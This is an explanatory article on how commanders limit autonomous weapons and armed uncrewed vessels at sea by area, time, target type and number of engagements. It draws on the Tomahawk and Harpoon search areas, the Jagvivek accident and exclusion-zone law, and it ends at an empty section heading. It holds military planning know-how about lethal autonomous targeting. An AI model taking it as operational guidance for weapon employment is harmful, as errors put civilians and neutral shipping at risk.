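# Limits of area, time and target type on autonomous weapons at sea

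## Why weapons at sea are given limits before they leave contact

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Navies have had a few kinds for decades, mainly mines and missiles. They are now also buying uncrewed surface vessels, which steer by remote control or by their own software, and some of these will carry weapons. Radio does not always reach a weapon at sea, so commanders who expect to lose contact can set engagement limits before it leaves. These are rules on where it may attack, for how long, which types of ship, and how many times. But both the targets and the bystanders keep moving after the commander has written the rules.

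An armed uncrewed vessel 1,000 nautical miles from its base, travelling at 10 knots (nautical miles an hour), is 100 hours from port, a little over four days. For much of that voyage it may be in communications denial, meaning it cannot exchange messages with its operators because of jamming, distance, damage or lost relays. This can happen without enemy action. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left US Navy uncrewed vessels floating off California and halted their operations, as Jeans reported in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Ukraine also had a Starlink outage in October 2026, which made US allies unhappy, according to Tucker's *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (2026).

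The commander of that vessel has three choices. One is to forbid it to attack whenever it has no link. This rule is the easiest to write and probably the easiest to check, but it lets an enemy disarm the vessel by jamming the link. Ukrainian drone makers have already had to deal with jamming. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on module from one Ukrainian firm that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the operator. Because the module covers only the last stretch of an attack, it does little for a ship that meets a possible target two days after losing contact.

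Another option is to maintain the link. More satellites or relay aircraft would help but cost money, and keeping the vessel closer to home would help but limit its reach. A vessel that transmits also gives an enemy something to detect, jam or take over. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), the UN institute UNIDIR distinguished between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable. It saw a paradox in the second question, since these systems are useful largely because they are silent, but that silence prevents anyone from updating their orders.

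The US military faced the same trade-off with LOCAAS, a small munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, writes that the weapon passed its tests but never entered service. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

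That leaves authorizing attacks in advance, within limits. Navies have long experience of something similar. UNIDIR points out that before satellites, poor communication forced governments to give naval commanders a great deal of freedom. But a captain out of contact could judge that the orders no longer fitted the situation, whereas an autonomous weapon has only the limits set before it left and whatever its software can infer from its sensor readings.

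### The four limits

Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who chooses the target. A person chooses a target or a specific group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets after a person activates it.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is blurry. Wood and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human input at the time. One of their examples is LRASM, a US long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out particular ships in a group. By Work's test, the same missile is semi-autonomous if an officer has chosen the group beforehand. Engagement limits are useful in either case, but they matter far more when no human has seen the target.

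An area limit confines attacks to a stretch of water. It ought to guarantee that ships elsewhere are safe from the weapon, so the commander has to worry only about what is inside the area or might enter it. A time limit ends the permission to attack at a set hour. Information about which ships are where becomes outdated, and the time limit ought to stop the weapon from acting on information that is days old.

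The limit on target class restricts the weapon to attacking certain types of object, such as warships or landing craft, and should protect everything else in the area. It is the most demanding of the four limits for the software because the weapon must distinguish one ship from another. An engagement cap sets how many attacks the weapon may make without new human approval. It doesn't ensure that any single attack is correct, but it limits the damage if the other limits fail. A wrong engagement, meaning an attack on an object outside the class the commander meant the weapon to attack, can happen with all four limits in force.

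Past American autonomous weapons had versions of three of these limits. According to Work, they would not start an attack unless the target matched a library of approved signatures, and they were restricted in how large an area they could search and for how long. The cap on the number of attacks hardly needed stating when the weapon was a single missile or torpedo, but it has to be chosen deliberately once a vessel carries a magazine.

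CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, is probably the best example of the value of such limits. Crews anchored it to the deep ocean floor, where its sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a hostile submarine, it would release a homing torpedo with no further human involvement. Work rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects in the mine's undersea domain, the mine reacted only to a particular type of acoustic signature, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept out.

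Very little of that applies to an armed vessel on the surface. Civilian ships are all around it, and because it moves, friendly crews cannot mark its position on a chart and stay away. Conditions have changed even underwater since 1979. Survey robots are now widely used, and UNIDIR expects the mix of civilian and military objects to grow.

### How long each weapon is alone

Operators rely more on the limits the longer a weapon is out of contact and the more it can do in that time.

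| Weapon | Time on its own | What it can still do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | Minutes to an hour or more | Search near the target's expected position and attack once; it cannot return |
| Loitering munition (an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area and strikes when it finds a target) | Hours | Circle, pass over a doubtful target, attack once |
| Uncrewed surface vessel | Days to months | Wait, move, go home, take new orders if the link returns, attack as often as its weapons allow |
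| Uncrewed underwater vessel | Days to months | Much the same, but messages reach it only over limited ranges while it is submerged |
| Mine | Months | Stay in place and attack once |

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and later retired without using it in combat, is at the short end. Work writes that a crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the missile found nothing there, it began a radar search of the area of uncertainty, the region the ship could have reached since it was last seen, given its possible speed. If the flight takes half an hour and the ship can make 30 knots, the ship will be at most 15 nautical miles from where it was at launch. In the 100 hours of the opening example, the same ship could travel 3,000 nautical miles, which would make the last sighting almost useless for finding it.

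UNIDIR warned that during very long missions, political aims or military strategy might shift, or the war might end, with no way to update the weapon's orders. In the 2026 fighting between the United States and Iran, a ceasefire began on April 8, and by mid-July President Trump had declared it over, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*. An armed vessel that left in late March on a four-month patrol and lost its link in the first week would have kept its wartime orders throughout the ceasefire.

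Designers aim to make such patrols possible, even if no navy yet plans them for its armed fleet. The builder of Seahawk, a US prototype, said that every mechanical and electrical system aboard is configured to run for months without maintenance or a crew, as The Maritime Executive reported in *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

Endurance also gives a weapon more options. A vessel can hold fire, shadow a doubtful contact, or leave the area and try to contact its operators, whereas a missile low on fuel has one decision left. US policy, as Work quotes it, requires a weapon to break off or seek further human input if it cannot finish within the time its commander intended. A surface vessel can do either, but a mine can do neither unless its designers have built in a switch-off. States saw the need for one early, and a 1907 convention requires free-floating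 mines to disable themselves within an hour, a rule that UNIDIR describes as ensuring a minimum level of control. CAPTOR, by contrast, lay in wait with a set of target signatures that nobody could update.

### Kill boxes on land and at sea

The military can already authorize attacks in advance by setting up a kill box, a defined three-dimensional area in which planners have coordinated attacks so that they can go ahead without further clearance. (Work uses the term more loosely, for any prescribed area that a weapon searches.) On land, planners can put the box beyond the front line, where they have no troops of their own, and study the roads and ridges that channel movement through it. People and vehicles come and go, but villages stay in place, so planners can mark them.

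The sea has no front line or terrain to help tell a warship from a ferry, and ships can cross a weapon's search area quickly. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles, equal to a square just under eight miles on a side. A freighter at 15 knots, about 17 miles an hour, would cross that square in less than half an hour. If the square lay on a shipping lane, every vessel the commander saw in it could be gone within an hour, with others in their place. The target may have left too. A larger search area would be more likely to keep the target inside, but it would also take in more neutral ships.

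Commanders send weapons where they expect targets, and UNIDIR observed that the most strategic parts of the sea tend to be crowded or contested, naming the Red Sea and the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas. Some specialists have nevertheless expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because it is relatively "uncluttered", which is true of the ocean as a whole, since most of it has nobody in it. The legal rules also differ between the high seas and territorial waters, so if the area set for a weapon is large, a ship can pass from one legal regime to another without leaving it.

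### What navies had in service by late 2026

American forces first used sea drones in combat in July 2026. Barrett reported that three Corsairs, 24-foot uncrewed boats with a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. The target was a fixed installation, so the strike avoided nearly all the difficulties described above.

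On October 8 the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for a US carrier strike group. "Imagine having more guns out there," said the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, who called the vessel both medium-sized and large. The Navy would not name the model, according to *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026). Seahawk is a plausible candidate because it had practised refueling with the destroyer *Chafee* in the weeks before. But Seahawk carried surveillance equipment and a submarine-tracking sonar but no weapons when the Navy received it in 2021, and The Maritime Executive notes that the Navy released no details of how the vessel was equipped for this deployment. Cao's remark is therefore weak evidence that the vessel is armed.

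In 2025 the Navy merged its large and medium vessel programs into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, with containerized weapons among the possible payloads. Gassler told the Senate in Navy testimony in 2026 that the Navy has since cancelled the program's competition and now wants to buy directly from companies that have developed vessels with their own money. In September it announced plans to order 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three firms (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, 2026).

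The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. A November 30 memo sets a January 7 deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and an October 1, 2027 date for its initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress has not yet passed the legislation that a new unified command needs.

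Ukraine has far more combat experience with these craft, most of it in the Black Sea. In November 2026 it attacked Russian ships in and near Benghazi, Libya, and sank a corvette in port there. Altman (2026), in *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, relays reports that a mothership launched the boats. Russia insists they set out from Albania, which Albania denies. In December the US Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, cautioned against relying too heavily on the Ukrainian campaign as a model, because his service has to carry its drones across thousands of miles of ocean and then sustain them for months.

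These operations don't show that any vessel chose its own targets. People chose the maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas before the Corsairs arrived. Any uncrewed vessel sailing with the *Roosevelt* may carry only sensors, or weapons that a human fires remotely. Seahawk's builders advertise autonomy in its navigation and machinery, but a ship that can steer itself across the Pacific may be unable to select targets. The lack of public evidence proves little, since militaries classify much of this work, as Wood and colleagues point out. Still, the sea weapons with a documented ability to select targets are mostly munitions such as CAPTOR and LRASM, along with ship defences such as the US Navy's Aegis system, which people supervise and can override. An uncrewed vessel that selects no targets itself may still carry a missile like LRASM, which could select the ship it hits after a human fires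 it remotely.

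## Drawing an area limit around ships that move

The area limit is the easiest of the four limits to write down. A commander gives the weapon corner positions, and its software checks whether a possible target lies inside them, allowing for some navigation error at the boundary. Choosing the corners is harder, because the area should contain the target when the weapon arrives, which may be hours after anyone last saw the target, and exclude as many other ships as possible.

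### Boxes, circles, corridors and moving boxes

The simplest area limit is a fixed polygon or a cell of a standard grid. US forces can use the Global Area Reference System, which divides the world into cells of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. Half a degree of latitude is 30 nautical miles, so a ship heading due north at 20 knots crosses a cell in an hour and a half. A commander can set a fixed area without a sighting, but needs a reason to expect enemy ships there during the mission (for example, it covers the approach to a naval base) and a fair idea of who else uses the water.

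A circle around a last known position suits a weapon sent after one particular ship. To draw it, the commander needs the reported position, an estimate of how wrong it could be, the time of the sighting and the ship's top speed.

A corridor is a strip along a route. If it is 10 nautical miles wide and 200 long, it covers 2,000 square nautical miles, and a ship following the route from end to end at 20 knots stays inside for ten hours. The same ship would cross a square of equal area in a little over two hours. But a corridor works only if the commander knows the route and something, such as shallow water or a strait, keeps the target on it. Merchant ships tend to use the same routes for the same reasons.

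The last type is a box that moves along the target's predicted track. It requires the ship's position, course and speed, and some confidence that the ship will hold that course and speed. Take a box 20 nautical miles on a side that starts out centred on a 20-knot ship. If the ship's real course is 10 degrees off the prediction, it will leave the box in just under three hours. If the ship turns around, it and the box will move apart at 40 knots, and the ship will leave the box in 15 minutes.

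A moving box covers 400 square nautical miles at any moment but passes over 1,600 in three hours, and the commander has to think about the bystanders and territorial waters in that whole area. A fixed outer boundary around the whole track, beyond which the weapon may not attack, would at least stop the box from moving into a neighbouring state's waters.

### How fast a sighting goes out of date

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy ship and then loses it. The reported position could be wrong by up to some distance r₀. If the ship's top speed is v, then after t hours it has gone at most vt in any direction, so it must be within r₀ + vt of the reported position. The area of uncertainty is the circle with that radius:

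A(t) = π(r₀ + vt)²

With a position error of 5 nautical miles and a speed of 20 knots, the circle has a radius of 25 nautical miles after one hour. The table shows how the radius grows over time at 20 and 30 knots.

| Time since the sighting | Area for a 20-knot ship (square nautical miles) | Area for a 30-knot ship (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 79 |
| 1 hour | 1,960 | 3,850 |
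| 3 hours | 13,300 | 28,400 |
| 6 hours | 49,100 | 107,500 |
| 24 hours | 739,000 | 1,651,000 |

After a day, the slower ship's circle is about the size of the Mediterranean. Once the ship has been moving for a while, doubling the elapsed time roughly quadruples the area. The error in the original position soon matters little. Doubling it to 10 nautical miles adds 44% to the area after one hour but only 2% after 24. A more recent report therefore reduces the area much more than a more accurate sensor does.

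Militaries often state the error in a ship's position as a circular error probable, the radius of a circle that has an even chance of containing the ship. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), Commander Cuccias worked through an attack on a ship 1,000 miles away (OTH stands for "over the horizon"). He started from a circular error probable of 100 miles and added the distance the ship could travel during the delay to get the radius of the search circle. His circle therefore had only an even chance of containing the ship even before it moved. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a planner who wants 95% confidence that the circle contains the ship has to start with about twice that radius.

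The elapsed time is counted from the sighting and includes the time needed to report it, make a decision and reach the area. An uncrewed vessel making 10 knots needs six hours to reach a sighting 60 nautical miles away. By then, the circle around a 20-knot ship covers 49,100 square nautical miles. The vessel also can't search as fast as the circle grows. If its sensors see 12 nautical miles to each side, it searches 240 square nautical miles an hour, while the circle is growing at more than 600 square nautical miles an hour at the moment of the sighting and faster after that. A vessel like this is better off waiting where enemy ships have to pass.

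The formula gives a worst case. Land blocks some directions, and a captain with a destination and limited fuel will probably not sail at full speed on an arbitrary course for a day. Planners who know where the ship was going can concentrate on the likelier parts of the circle, but they can then no longer guarantee that the ship is in the area they chose. The enemy captain may also know that someone saw the ship, which is a good reason to take an unlikely course.

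The commander therefore has to choose between a small box that the target may leave and a large one that may take in more merchant ships. A box 60 nautical miles on a side covers 3,600 square nautical miles, and a 20-knot ship can cross it in three hours, or leave it in half that time if it starts in the middle. A box large enough to be sure of holding the ship for six hours has to contain the whole circle of 49,100 square nautical miles. That circle is 25 times as large as the one after the first hour, and it would hold 25 times as many merchant ships if they were spread evenly across the sea. Traffic is uneven, however, and straits and port approaches, where a small fixed box works best, are among the busiest waters.

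### Search areas for Harpoon and the anti-ship Tomahawk

Navies have worked with this problem since they began firing missiles at ships beyond the horizon. The Soviet Styx missile, which entered service around 1960, could fly slightly beyond the range of its launching boat's radar. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) explains that the missile's designers gave it an autopilot so that a crew could fire it along a bearing. Near the target, the missile's own radar switched on and took over guidance.

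The US Navy's Harpoon, in service from 1977, gave crews more to decide. *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (Hatch, Luber and Walker, 1992) lists the choices a crew makes before launch: the aimpoint, the search, the form of the final attack, and waypoints along the route. After launch, the missile needs no help from the ship or aircraft that fired it. It flies its planned course at very low altitude and turns on its radar near the target area. When the radar detects a target, it locks on and guides the missile in.

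These settings are a kind of area limit because they determine which patch of sea the radar examines. The crew decides where Harpoon's search begins, but the target then depends on what the radar finds. According to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, a planned extended-range version would have kept searching in a cloverleaf pattern if it failed to detect its first target. The Navy dropped that version after the Cold War.

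The anti-ship Tomahawk had a much longer range, so its area of uncertainty was larger. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), which draws mostly on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, puts the missile's maximum flight distance at 450 nautical miles but its effective range at about 250, because the remaining distance was used to fly a search pattern. The crew planned the flight to give the missile the best chance of detecting its target without also detecting innocent merchant ships.

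To make this possible, the Navy built a system that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into one picture of the ships at sea. Hatch and colleagues describe trials called Outlaw Shark, in which a ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine simulated anti-ship Tomahawk launches in the Mediterranean. The shipboard control system that followed chose a search pattern and computed a probability of success for each attack.

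According to Naval Gazing, the delay between sensor and shooter fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than one. At about 500 knots, the speed Cuccias gives for the Tomahawk, a 250-mile flight takes half an hour. By the formula, if the report is four hours old at launch, a 20-knot ship could be anywhere in 28,400 square nautical miles when the missile arrives, compared with 3,850 if the report is one hour old. No plausible increase in the missile's speed would have reduced the area as much.

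GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, reported that the Navy's own tests still found its ability to target ships over the horizon "seriously limited", with ship identification especially weak. Nyland (1979), in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, had already modelled battles in which attackers were unsure which ship was which, and concluded that this confusion limited the missiles more than the defences did.

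Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which the Navy fired 139 anti-ship Tomahawks. Seventeen hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the other 61 hit none of these. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the original target. If the commander meant to hit any enemy warship, half the missiles succeeded and only the eight neutral hits were wrong engagements, though these still made up about one in ten of all hits. That proportion doesn't carry over to other waters, because it depends on the number and position of neutral ships in the simulation.

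A U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the missile's short service life to the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. By the time the Navy retired it in the 1990s, the end of the Cold War had also removed the fleet it was meant to attack.

A replacement, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, has now arrived. It has a range of about 1,000 miles, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* (2026). Janes, the defence intelligence publisher, judges that the Navy probably used it in combat for the first time in the 2026 war with Iran. The evidence is a photograph of a missile with a dark coating and President Trump's statement that US forces had sunk nine Iranian warships. It does not show what the missile was aimed at.

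A 1,000-mile missile flight takes about two hours, during which a 20-knot ship can travel 40 nautical miles. Updating the missile in flight can correct for this movement. *Tomahawk*, a fact sheet from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), describes how operators can redirect the land-attack version through a satellite link. If communications are cut off, the crew has to rely on a search area chosen before launch.

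### The *Jagvivek*

On December 12, 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon at a target hulk in the Navy's Pacific Missile Range, northwest of Hawaii. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead hit the superstructure of an Indian merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*, near the radio room and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

Conditions for keeping bystanders away were about as good as they get at sea, because it was peacetime and the Navy had chosen the place and time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy had given notice four days earlier that the range would be in use, and it broadcast warnings over marine radio. A spokesman said the Navy normally surveyed the area thoroughly for ships and aircraft before firing, but he couldn't yet confirm that it had done so that day.

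The Navy said that the *Jagvivek* had entered restricted waters. Its statement, which Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988) also printed, said that the crew had fired the missile close enough to the merchant ship's path for the seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target". But the captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said that the range had given him a course to steer and had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear.

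These accounts put the failure in different places. If the Navy was right, a ship sailed into a closed area despite the notice, and whatever survey took place before launch missed it or failed to stop the shot. If the captain was right, the range knew about the ship, was talking to it, and was mistaken about where it was or where the danger ended. Either way, someone treated the area as clear when it wasn't. (The press reports are shaky on some details. The Los Angeles Times gives the ship's length as 550 feet and Deseret News as 250.)

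The *Jagvivek* was already close to the missile's path at launch, so the growth of the area of uncertainty can't explain this accident. The Los Angeles Times gives the Harpoon a nominal range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles an hour, which means a flight of less than six minutes. A freighter at 15 knots covers about 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The pilot could see neither the target hulk nor the freighter.

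The accident is strong evidence against treating a notice to mariners as information about where ships are. A navy uses the notice to ask captains to stay out of an area. Some captains won't receive it, some will misjudge their position, and outside territorial waters a navy has no general power to order foreign ships away. An uncrewed vessel that spends three days in an assigned area faces the same problem, without range staff to watch for ships. One accident can't show how often such accidents happen, and a better seeker than Harpoon's 1970s design might have distinguished the freighter from the hulk.

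### What the law says about exclusion zones

The area limit in a weapon's orders is a private instruction from the commander. An exclusion zone is a sea area that a party to a war publicly declares dangerous or closed to shipping. The two are easy to confuse because a navy might well declare a zone and then send in weapons with the same boundary. Programming those weapons to treat anything inside the zone as a target would be a serious legal mistake.

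The San Remo Manual of 1994 is the main statement of the rules. A group of lawyers and naval officers wrote it to set out the law of war at sea, and although it isn't a treaty, navies and courts draw on it heavily. Under the manual, a belligerent cannot escape its duties under the law of war by establishing a zone, and the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone's size, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The belligerent must have due regard for neutral states' use of the sea and provide safe passage where the zone would seriously impede access to neutral ports. It must also publish the zone's location, start time, duration and restrictions.

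The Newport Manual, a restatement that the US Naval War College published in 2023, makes the same central point, that a protected ship does not become a lawful target by crossing the line. Schmitt and Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), cite the underlying rule that the parties to a conflict must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects "at all times". After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz's order to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones had violated the 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare.

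A zone can still affect a decision to attack. If most neutral ships heed the warning, the zone will contain fewer bystanders, and a ship that stays after repeated warnings gives an officer a reason to look harder at it. A crewed warship can then hail the ship, shadow it or send a boarding party. An uncrewed vessel cannot send a boarding party, and it is unclear whether it may stop merchant ships at all, because only warships have that right. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, point out that the standard definition of a warship requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and that states have not settled whether uncrewed vessels qualify. If a weapon can only attack or hold fire, a ship's presence in the zone should never be the only condition for attacking it, but one of several.

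Britain's zone in the 1982 Falklands War is the best-known modern example. On April 12 Britain closed the waters within 200 nautical miles of the islands to Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries. From April 30 it extended the ban to all ships and aircraft supporting the Argentine occupation, and said it would regard any ship there without permission from London as hostile and liable to attack. The literal wording goes further than the San Remo Manual would allow. The zone covered about 125,700 square nautical miles, and few neutral ships had any reason to be there, so the wording was hardly tested.

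Most of the trouble over the Falklands exclusion zones in 1982 came from attacks outside them. On May 2 the British submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* southwest of the British zone, killing 323 people. The attack was lawful on the usual view, because an enemy warship is a military objective anywhere outside neutral waters. Britain had also warned on April 23 that it would act against threatening ships anywhere. The sinking was still controversial, partly because many people had thought that ships outside the zone were safe. On June 8 Argentine aircraft bombed the *Hercules*, a Liberian-flagged tanker sailing empty nearly 500 miles from the islands. The US Supreme Court later described its position as outside both sides' exclusion zones. The tanker was a neutral merchant ship and would have been an unlawful target inside or outside the zones.

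During the Iran-Iraq War, both sides drew zones across some of the world's busiest tanker routes in the Gulf. Iran declared the waters off its coast a war zone in 1980. Iraq announced a zone around Iran's oil terminal at Kharg Island in 1982 and said it would attack ships inside it whatever their flag. Over the following years the two sides attacked hundreds of merchant ships, many of them neutral. Some of the tankers carried exports that paid for Iran's war, and lawyers disagree about whether that could make them lawful targets, but no one seriously argues that being inside a zone was enough.

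Iraqi pilots often fired at radar contacts without seeing them. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The National Interest's *USS Stark* places the ship outside the war zone but near its boundary, and EBSCO's reference article places it in international waters. Iraq insisted the frigate had been inside its zone. A pilot who fires at any large contact on the wrong side of a line follows much the same rule as a weapon with an area limit but no effective limit on target type. Under such a rule, a small error about the boundary or the ship's position is enough to kill people.

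### Warning merchant ships without warning the enemy

A navy that publishes the exact area in which its weapons will attack protects the merchant ships that stay out of it, but it also tells enemy captains where not to go, because anyone can read a notice to mariners.

A ship can go around a box with little delay. If a warship's planned route runs through the centre of a box 60 nautical miles on a side, starting 100 nautical miles before the centre and ending 100 beyond it, skirting the box adds about 12 nautical miles, or 37 minutes at 20 knots. This detour is a success if the commander only wanted to keep the enemy out of that water, as with a declared minefield. If the commander wanted to sink the ship, the detour defeats that aim before the weapon arrives.

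Timing makes the problem worse for any box based on a sighting, because the target can keep moving while other ships are being warned. The Navy gave four days' notice of the Pacific exercise, and in four days a 20-knot ship can travel 1,920 nautical miles. A navy can give shorter notice over marine radio, but merchant ships need hours to change their plans and get clear, and the sighting becomes more out of date during that time. A moving box is even harder, because publishing its track would reveal which ship the navy was following and how well.

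One possible solution is to declare a large zone and keep the real engagement area secret somewhere inside it. The 60-mile box would take up less than 3% of the Falklands circle, so an enemy who knew only the circle would learn little about where the box was. But neutral ships would have to avoid the other 97% too, and the San Remo Manual's limit on size makes it hard to justify closing a wide area mainly to hide a smaller one. In a busy sea, the large zone would also cut off ports.

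The other option is to declare nothing. A navy must publish any exclusion zone it sets up, but it doesn't need one if it intends to attack only enemy warships, which the law allows anywhere outside neutral waters. Declaring nothing keeps the area secret and avoids pressing neutrals to leave. But without a warning, merchant ships will be in the area in their normal numbers, and their safety will depend on how well the weapon can recognize them.

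The boundary may not stay secret anyway if the weapon stays in one place for days. An enemy could send a few cheap boats towards an uncrewed vessel from different directions and note where it reacts. Once the enemy knows the boundary, its ships can fire at the vessel from just outside it, and a strict area limit would forbid the vessel to fire back. The commander could add an exception for self-defence, but then the area limit would no longer protect a ship outside the boundary that the vessel mistakes for its attacker.

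## Limiting how long a weapon may search and attack

A weapon that stays inside its assigned area can still act on old information. The time limit restricts how much time can pass between the commander's last assessment of the facts and the weapon's strike.

The information behind a decision to attack is usually older than the decision itself. A commander might act on a report that is two hours old. If the crew launches the weapon an hour later, and it travels for six hours and searches for four before it finds a target, the attack relies on information that is 13 hours old, even though the order may set only a four-hour limit on the search.

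### How quickly each fact goes out of date

A commander relies on several kinds of information, some of which go out of date much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates of how long each kind stays good enough to justify an attack. They don't come from any navy's doctrine.

| Information | Rough lifetime | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one enemy ship | 10 minutes to 2 hours | At 20 knots the ship moves 20 nautical miles in an hour |
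| Positions of neutral ships | 1 to 4 hours | A 15-knot freighter crosses a 60-mile box in four hours |
| Positions of friendly ships | A few hours to a day | They follow a plan until someone changes it |
| Usual shipping routes | Weeks | Owners reroute ships when insurance costs or risks rise |
| Rules of engagement (a government's orders on when its forces may fire) | Days to weeks | The government can replace them in minutes |
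| The state of war itself | Weeks to years | A ceasefire can take effect within hours |

Rules of engagement stay correct until someone changes them. A commander can calculate how far a ship may have moved since a sighting, but can only estimate the chance that the rules have changed. If the chance of a change on any one day is p, the chance of at least one change in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% a day, that is 8% after four days and 45% after 30. The daily chance would be much higher during peace talks.

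A weapon's own sensors can partly make up for old information. A vessel with a good radar doesn't need a fresh report of the enemy's position if it can find the enemy itself. It can also detect nearby merchant ships, and if it recognizes them reliably, the age of the commander's traffic picture matters much less. But no radar or camera can detect that a government has changed its rules of engagement or agreed to a ceasefire. Every weapon therefore needs a time limit, which should be a few hours if it is poor at telling ships apart but might safely be days if it is good at it.

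### When the clock starts

A commander can limit the total mission time, the time in the attack area, or the time since last contact. If a vessel needs 100 hours to reach its area, a 24-hour limit on total mission time would expire before it arrived, while a 24-hour limit on time in the area would start only on arrival.

| The clock starts at | When the vessel may attack in its area | Greatest age of the judgement |
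|---|---|---|
| Launch | Never | None, since no attack is possible |
| Arrival | Hours 100 to 124 | 124 hours |
| Last contact, at hour 60 | Never | None, since no attack is possible |
| Last contact, at hour 90 | Hours 100 to 114 | 24 hours, if the commander reviewed the mission at hour 90 |

Suppose a vessel travels at 10 knots to a search area 1,000 nautical miles away, under an order that permits attacks for 24 hours. If the 24 hours start at launch, the permission expires with 760 nautical miles still to go. If they start on arrival, attacks by the end of that period will be based on a judgement more than five days old. A busy officer could easily miss this, because the order mentions only "24 hours".

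An arrival clock also does not limit how old the judgement can become. If a storm delays the vessel by two days, its permission to attack will last until hour 172. If the clock pauses whenever the vessel leaves the area, a vessel that spends 12 hours inside, 48 hours away and another 12 inside will also be free to attack until hour 172. The commander can prevent this by adding a date and time after which the vessel may not attack, whatever the clock shows.

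Counting from the last contact best serves the purpose of a time limit, because a commander who is in contact can reconsider. One way to do this is expiring authority, which is permission that lapses at a set time unless a valid message renews it. But only a message that follows a human review should reset the clock. If any message counted, an automatic status exchange with headquarters at hour 90 would restart the clock even if nobody there had looked at the mission, and the judgement behind it would still be 90 hours old.

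The law of war requires commanders to consider the circumstances at the time of an attack, but the treaty definition of an attack doesn't specify when one begins, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021). An attack by an autonomous weapon might begin when people program it, when they activate it, or when it reaches the area and starts to search. For the vessel with the 100-hour transit, a legal assessment made at launch would be current if the attack begins at activation, but four days old if it begins on arrival.

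One treaty seems to treat placing a mine as the decisive act, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably activating it. They see a possible exception for weapons that people activate elsewhere and that start searching only when they reach their search area. An armed vessel on a long transit fits that description. It is also unclear whether a vessel that leaves to avoid a storm and then returns has begun a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment, or has resumed the earlier one, which might not.

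States have not set a maximum age for an assessment. The dominant view, according to Boulanin and colleagues, is that it must be made closer in time to the use of force when the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present. On that view, a day-old assessment might be acceptable in an empty part of the South Atlantic but not in the Strait of Malacca. Some states and experts go further, holding that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires someone to supervise the weapon throughout and be able to call off the attack. A vessel cut off from communications could not meet that standard, however short its time limit. Others answer that the law requires only precautions that are feasible at the time.

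### Fuel as a time limit

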